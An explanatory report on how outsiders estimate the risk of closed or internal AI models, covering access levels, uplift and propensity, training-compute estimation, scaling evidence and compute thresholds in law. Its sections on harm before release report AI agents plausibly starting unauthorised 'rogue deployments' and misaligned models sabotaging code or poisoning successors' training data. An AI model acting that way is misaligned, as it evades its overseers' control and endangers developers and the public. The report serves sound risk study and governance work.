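# Estimating the risk of unreleased or closed AI models from observable indicators

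## What outsiders can and cannot see of a closed model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study its inner workings and alter it. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and several of their closest competitors keep the weights of their best models private. A closed model is one whose weights outsiders cannot obtain, even if millions of people use it through an app. A released model is one the public can use, whether its weights are open or closed. An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests without making it available to the public.

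By late 2026 some of the most capable models were internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The claim rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and hardly anyone outside the two companies can check it.

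Outsiders have to estimate the risk of an unreleased or closed model from proxies, which are observable signs of something they can't observe directly. The usual proxies are the amount of computation used in training, results on standard tests (benchmarks), the timing of earlier releases, the developer's own disclosures, and incidents in which a model did something it should not have done.

### Four cases of access

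How much an outsider can learn depends on what they can obtain, which their job title doesn't reliably indicate. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the artefacts an investigator can obtain, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. An ordinary outsider, with no contract or legal powers, encounters four cases.

| Case | Test access | Other evidence | What stays hidden |
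|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can run, inspect and retrain the model | Independent scores; model size, which helps in estimating compute; developer's documentation; incident reports from users | Usually the training data and methods; who runs copies, and for what |
| Closed but public | Queries through a product or interface, with safeguards switched on | Developer's and independent scores; indirect compute clues; safety documents; user reports and incidents | Weights and inner workings; behaviour without safeguards; variants for internal use |
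| Restricted release | None, except for selected partners | Developer's scores and safety documents; indirect compute clues; whatever partners publish | Any means of repeating the tests; how partners use the model |
| Internal only | None | Occasional announcements, leaks and staff accounts; clues from data centres; incidents that reach third parties | Often the model's very existence |

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated the DeepSeek and Qwen models listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* with no company involvement. It evaluated every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list in partnership with the model's developer. Having the weights is still less than what the forensic literature calls white-box access, which also includes the training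 data, the training settings and the whole production pipeline.

Outsiders have black-box access to a closed but public model, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of testing only the commercial product. Guardrails can hide how much the model could do without them, and rate limits on queries can keep the number of trials too small for a statistically sound result. But a public model also produces evidence that its developer does not control. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors.

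Even published scores need careful interpretation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and such information rarely includes the precise test conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known restricted release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) dates its internal use from 24 February 2026 and its announcement to 7 April. At the announcement, Anthropic gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic also published detailed benchmark results, but outsiders could not reproduce them without access to the model.

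Developers do not have to publish even the numbers for an internal model. Kwon and Casper say that information flows only outward from the company, and only when the company chooses. They say regulators cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. The law has begun to change this slightly. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI, requires developers to send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. The summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026).

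AI companies occasionally give third parties access to their internal models or data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Each company could redact what it did not want published, and could withdraw silently before approving any of its non-public information for the report. In the autumn, METR spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data. That work revealed three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the resulting report, opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most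 informative, so the public has METR's conclusions without much of their support. Even this is more than the public usually gets, because details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies themselves, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes.

The four cases are also stages, and a model can pass through several of them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public could try it. One underlying model can also be in two cases at once, since developers keep "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, for research and testing. Testing the public version reveals something about the variant's abilities but very little about its restraint. Some models may never leave the internal stage. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this to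 become more common, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a tool than as a product, and selling it would help rivals.

### Risk, capability, propensity and uplift

A risk estimate gives the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period. "There is a 2% chance that someone uses this model within the next year to shut down a hospital network" is a risk estimate, whether or not the figure is accurate. "This model is dangerous" is too vague to be one because it gives no probability, specific harm or period. The period matters as much as the harm because a steady, independent 1% chance each month comes to about 11% over a year.

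One way harm can arise is through misuse, in which a person intends harm and a model helps them do it. The quantity to estimate is uplift, which is how much the model raises that person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. If a public model already explains a dangerous procedure well enough, a better internal model may add little uplift for that procedure. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to compare the help an internal model gives a malicious employee with the help public models offer.

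In the other kind of case, the model causes harm by its own actions, such as sabotaging code it has been told to improve, and no person needs to intend the harm. The relevant measure is propensity, which is how often a model behaves harmfully when it is able to. Propensity differs from capability, which is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw the ability out. A model may be able to break into a server but almost never try, or it may try often but be too weak to succeed.

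Researchers differ on which harms to include. Brundage and colleagues count unreliability, such as buggy code that damages a user's property, as unintended behaviour, while Delaney and colleagues exclude such errors and cover only intentional or goal-directed harm. Two estimates for the same model can therefore differ because they cover different harms, so it helps to check what each one includes before comparing the percentages.

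### Why a model can do harm before release

A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) contrasts such models with cars, which are crash-tested, and toys, which are tested for choking hazards. Testing before launch makes sense for those products because their main hazard is to the customer.

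Theft is the earliest risk, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training has produced them. Taking a model off the market ends misuse through the product, and a company can also stop its staff from using the model, but neither step deletes the weights. A thief could train away the safety behaviour and run the model without the developer's monitoring. Still, theft is a weak reason to think internal models are riskier than public ones. Delaney and colleagues judge an internal model to be no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

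Internal use is a stronger reason. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and may have permissions that no customer would get, such as writing to the company's code or launching training runs. An employee could use such a system to cause harm, or the system could misbehave unprompted. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their account of internal permissions speculative because public evidence was lacking. More evidence is now available. METR concluded in its assessment of February and March 2026 that internal AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust. Mills attributes the July 2026 break-in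 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

Automated research is another source of risk, because developers use their current models to build the next ones and a fault in an internal model can spread to its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, slip vulnerabilities into code or poison its successors' training data. The harm might appear only later, in a product that had passed its tests. Oversight that keeps up with human researchers may also be too slow for automated research. In its autumn 2026 assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control and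 used the models largely as assistants.

Releasing a model can still cause harm. Withholding it prevents misuse by the general public, and METR accepts that testing before launch can prevent many harms of that kind. Secrecy also offers a little protection against theft, since people don't try to steal a model they haven't heard of. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Whether withholding lowers the risk depends on the harm in question.

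### The estimate as a chain

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's risk in two main steps. First, they use the observable evidence to assign probabilities to a range of plausible capabilities. Then they estimate the probability of harm from the model's capability, propensity, safeguards and use. Since they know none of these factors for certain, they average the probability of harm over all the possibilities, weighting each by how likely it is.

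Let *O* stand for everything the outsider has observed, *c* for the model's capability, and *z* for the combination of its propensity, its safeguards and its use (who runs it, on what tasks, with which permissions). For a stated harm *H* within a stated period:

$$P(H \mid O) = \sum_{c}\sum_{z} P(H \mid c, z)\,P(z \mid c, O)\,P(c \mid O)$$

Here $P(c \mid O)$ is the estimate of a model's capability from compute, benchmarks and release history. $P(z \mid c, O)$ is the estimate of its behaviour and circumstances, which is largely guesswork for an internal model. $P(H \mid c, z)$ is the chance of harm given that capability, behaviour and circumstances. Outsiders can study this last term only on models they can examine, so they must assume it also holds for unreleased ones.

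An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to sum over the possible capability levels. Suppose an outsider gives a 70% chance that a company's internal model only matches the best public one, and a 30% chance that it is a full step ahead. Suppose also that, with propensity, safeguards and use held fixed, the yearly probability of the harm is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. The estimate is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. Using only the most likely capability level would give 1%. Most of the risk comes from the less likely possibility, which is common when harm rises steeply with capability.

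The formula also doesn't account for where *O* comes from, which is a weakness in practice. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that disclosures such as scores on benchmarks of AI research skill, or the share of a company's computing devoted to internal models, can serve as proxies for the severity of risk. But the company decides what to disclose, so a careful estimate has to interpret a good score differently depending on whether the developer publishes every result or only the flattering ones.

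Better access narrows the risk estimate but does not settle it. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same private evidence about Anthropic's models of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

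### Who needs the estimate

An estimate can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and these errors are rarely equally bad. If action would prevent the harm, acting is better once the probability of harm exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from acting when no harm was coming and *M* is the loss from failing to act when it was. The threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and 1% if a miss is 99 times worse.

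Regulators face large losses if they miss a dangerous model, but their tolerance for false alarms depends on what actions they can take. A mistaken order to hand over documents does little harm, so a low probability of danger justifies one, while blocking a launch requires a higher probability. Outside estimates also help regulators decide where to look. Kwon and Casper observe that one proposed US federal law would let officials demand code and weights, but officials would already have to know which companies to investigate.

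Evaluators have little time, so following a false lead leaves fewer days for other tests. The research group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If evaluators miss a real danger, they will have vouched for a dangerous model. But they also have reason to avoid false alarms because they depend on good relations with the companies. METR acknowledges this openly and says that in its report on early 2026 it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

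A developer that overestimates a competitor may speed up its own work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing towards internal use could have this effect. If it did, a false alarm would add to the danger. A developer that underestimates a competitor loses market position, so it has a commercial reason to prefer overestimating, even though that error is worse for everyone else.

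The public bears the harm and has the least say. For most people, a false alarm means needless worry or a delayed useful product, and a missed risk means no chance to prepare. METR gives the example of image generation, where people are easier to fool if they don't know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. Investors and insurers, whom Brundage and colleagues add to the list, have to price the risk. They lose money on errors in either direction, so they have the clearest interest in an accurate probability.

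## Training compute: how it is estimated from outside and what it predicts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, and engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Outsiders often start with compute because it requires chips, buildings, electricity and money, which leave more traces than a file of weights does. A compute estimate provides evidence about a model's capability but almost none about its propensity or safeguards.

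Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, keeps a public database of training compute estimates. Its staff take the figure from the developer's publications where they can, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Otherwise they estimate it from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run.

### Estimating compute from outside

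If the size of the model and the amount of training data are known, a short formula gives the compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

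Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and *N* should count only those. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token. It was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the May 2025 version is 4.0 × 10²⁴, about a fifth higher. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly raise the formula's result about 18-fold, to 6.0 × 10²⁵.

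Developers of closed models rarely publish *N* or *D*, so outsiders must estimate both, and the errors multiply. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of nine. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the comparable margin is a factor of about five.

Analysts who know more about the hardware than about the model can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieves (utilisation) and the duration:

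$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. At 35% utilisation the run takes 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other plausible values change the answer considerably:

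| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is 3.3 times the lowest, even though the number of chips is the same. The number format adds uncertainty, since an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Companies often announce the size of their clusters but seldom reveal how long a run lasted or whether it used the whole cluster.

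Prices offer a weaker clue. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a larger model costs more to serve. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, compared OpenAI's prices per million tokens, which were $75 for input and $150 for output with GPT-4.5, against $5 and $15 with GPT-4o. He concluded that the difference, a factor of 10 to 15, probably reflects GPT-4.5's size. Even if he is right, the price is evidence only about the number of parameters, *N*, and not the amount of training text, *D*. Training a model ten times larger takes ten times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, but a hundred times if that also grows tenfold. Prices also include an unknown profit margin.

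A model's output speed can put an upper limit on its number of active parameters, because the chips have to read every active parameter from memory to produce a token. Eight H100s together read about 27 terabytes per second, so if each parameter takes up one byte and the model writes 100 tokens per second, it can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. This limit depends on the assumption that the model runs on eight chips, and it fails if the provider uses a common technique that lets the model confirm several guessed tokens in one pass.

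An analyst with no information about hardware or model size can still estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a study of Chinese and Western compute trends. The method assumes the model's developer was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models, so it overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model. The estimate also can't serve as independent evidence of capability, because the analyst derived it from a capability score.

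Analysts can look at data centres when a developer hasn't announced a model, a case where none of these methods helps much. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and planning files and permits for backup generators often give the power supply. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so a 150-megawatt site can hold about 107,000 of them. If they all worked on one training run for 90 days at 50% utilisation, they would perform 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The analyst also needs to know the generation of the chips, since newer ones do more computation per watt.

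That figure is only an upper limit on the compute used in a secret training run. From outside, a data centre training one large model looks much like one serving customers or running thousands of small experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The limit also holds only if the analyst counts every site the company owns or rents. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying GPT-4.5 needed more compute than a single cluster could supply.

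Spending gives a similar, very loose upper bound on training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at about $9 billion for 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, $9 billion buys 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 70 times Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI could therefore have trained many models with as much compute as GPT-5 without anyone noticing from its accounts.

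### Estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Epoch AI labels each estimate of training compute "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, the labels have corresponded to 90% confidence intervals. A confident estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a likely one within a factor of 10, and a speculative one within a factor of 30.

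The evidence for GPT-4.5 is less direct. Epoch AI considers it very likely that the model used more compute than GPT-5, and expects that it cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. But an example in the same article uses $200 million for GPT-4.5, so its cost is uncertain by more than a factor of two. The blogger tmychow states in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute in pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁶.

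| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | Calculated from tmychow's ratio | About 10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 3 |
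| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 0.2 |

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue it. An outsider who extrapolated from earlier releases would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of about 15.

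Epoch AI traces the change to post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which suddenly made extra post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

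This explains why OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs specially prepared data. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's coding as a "big disaster" because it was worse than that of Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

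Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, so GPT-5 may still have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. It estimated that developers could increase reasoning-related training about tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning training would soon take up much of the training budget, and total compute would return to its earlier growth rate.

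Outsiders know even less about the compute of newer closed models. Epoch AI's table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in the first half of 2026.

### Why compute predicts capability on average

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Researchers measure its error with log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Averaging the result over all *T* tokens in a test text gives the log-perplexity:

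$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Lower log-perplexity is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and at 0.76, about 47%.

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the relation on more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a developer that divides its compute well between a bigger model and more data, their fitted values imply roughly

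$$L = E + kC^{-0.154}$$

where *E* is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself and *k* is a constant. Ten times more compute removes about 30% of the gap between the loss and the floor.

Better prediction usually brings better performance on practical tasks. Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024 allow a fairly clean test of this, because they range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, which left little time for training methods to improve. Tmychow fitted a trend between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for these models and extrapolated it to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 performed as well as the trend predicted or slightly better. So when the training method stays about the same, more compute leads to more capability.

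Training compute predicts capability much less well when models come from different companies and years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 is less than one point ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, although it used about 120 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-5 scores higher than both. Epoch AI observes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. An exceptionally large training run is therefore weak evidence that a company has the best model.

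### What OpenAI's pretraining figures reveal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports internal measurements of log-perplexity for the company's base models (the models right after pretraining). GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and writes that one model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

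The chart includes a model that OpenAI hasn't released. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this model is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, the best of the named models. This is much better evidence than outsiders normally have about an internal model. It shows that OpenAI has a stronger base model, but not how well the finished system performs.

The chart also supports Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. Thezvi reads it as showing that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the much larger GPT-4.5. If so, most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the base models improved quickly.

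Outsiders can't turn these figures into compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI doesn't provide. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but he doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute.

The floor *E* is also unknown, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Using the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues, which may not fit OpenAI's data, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 6 times the compute if the floor is 0.3, and more than 70 times if it is 0.6. Either figure would include the effects of both extra computation and better methods.

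The choice of test data is another difficulty. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Developers have shifted their training towards code, so newer models might look better on this test than they would on general text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way the models were measured partly explains the shape of the curve, though thezvi doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this.

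Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the worry about code. He measured the log-perplexity of the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Results on the three sets were strongly correlated, and his conclusions barely changed with the choice of set, though he tested no leading closed models.

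Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. These two scores can be compared because Microsoft splits text into the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says labs' scores are not directly comparable. He suggests measuring the error per byte of text, which would remove the dependence on tokens but still require a common test set.

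### Why the relation between compute and capability drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute, through better data, model designs and training procedures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

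Because efficiency compounds, a fixed amount of compute soon means something different. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start:

| Years later | 3-fold improvement a year | 6-fold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
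| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can reproduce that capability with a tenth of the original compute after about 25 months. If it falls sixfold a year, this takes about 15 months. A regulator who wanted a compute threshold to keep covering models with that capability would have to lower the threshold at the same rate.

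The same arithmetic applies to an outsider judging an internal model. Suppose a company's internal model used three times as much compute as a public model trained a year earlier. If training efficiency tripled over that year, the internal model is equivalent to one trained the old way with nine times the public model's compute. If efficiency rose sixfold, the figure is eighteen times. An outsider who ignored efficiency would treat the difference as only threefold.

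Reinforcement learning, in which the developer has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded, also weakens the relation. It accounts for much of the post-training behind GPT-5. Its compute is also hard to estimate, because the model has to generate attempts before learning from them. Generating each token takes about 2*N* operations and learning from it takes another 6*N*, and an analyst who knows only the size of the pretraining data will miss both.

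Ivanov tried to measure how much capability comes from outside pretraining. He fitted the ECI scores of his 19 models to their release dates and the log-perplexity of their base models. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half that pace would continue even if base models stopped getting better. He is unsure whether this applies to the best closed models. If it does, an outsider who knew exactly how good an internal base model was would still not know a large part of the finished system's capability.

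Distillation also hides compute. A developer uses a large model to produce training data for a small one, which then performs better than its own training compute would suggest. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one, and there is no agreed answer. The question matters most for unreleased models, because a developer can use an internal model it never releases to improve smaller public ones.

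A user can also raise performance after training by using more compute at run time. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that answers in 1,000, and training totals include neither amount. Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity doesn't capture this either, because reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its prediction of text. A developer can give an internal model far more run-time compute than it could afford to offer customers, so estimates from training compute may be too low for the models outsiders can't test.

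### Compute thresholds in law

Despite these problems, legislators have built compute into several laws. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

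The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, market reach, and the number of registered users. The Act presumes significant reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can't use market reach to identify an internal model, but it could use several of the other criteria.

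California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places additional duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, in an attempt to include capable models that distillation keeps below the threshold.

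The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier example would cross the EU threshold in just over three days and the American one in 33. On Epoch AI's central estimates, GPT-4 and GPT-5 exceed 10²⁵ but not 10²⁶, Grok 4 exceeds both, and DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeds neither. But if the estimate for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁷. Outsiders therefore can't verify whether it exceeds either threshold, and enforcement depends on the developer's own records.

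The best-known defence of thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is a good first filter because it correlates with capability and potential harm, is easy to measure, is hard to reduce without losing performance, and can be known before training starts. Regulators can also check it against records held by others, such as cloud providers. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold to identify models that deserve closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take.

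This defence holds despite much of the evidence on efficiency. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter if they trigger only a notification and an evaluation, but misses are more serious. DeepSeek-V3.2 is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but scores about 20 ECI points higher than the original GPT-4, which is above it. If GPT-4's capabilities justified scrutiny in 2023, the threshold misses a much more capable model less than three years later.

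Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, objected to compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Pachocki's essay supports her second point, where he writes that it was not at all clear in advance that the abilities he lists would appear at those levels of log-perplexity. Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the distribution of current models, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would still pick out the largest runs, but as models grew, an older one might no longer be scrutinized even if it remained just as dangerous.

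A more recent objection concerns models far below any threshold. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Size isn't the same as training compute, since developers often train small models on more text. Puri also estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases, and found that ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough for all of them.

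Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, which he acknowledges is not fully proven. The campaigns also involve fraud and manipulation, which need far less capability than, say, finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. So his results are strong evidence that training-compute thresholds don't protect against cheap, widespread abuse, but weaker evidence against using them to find the first models with some new and more dangerous ability.

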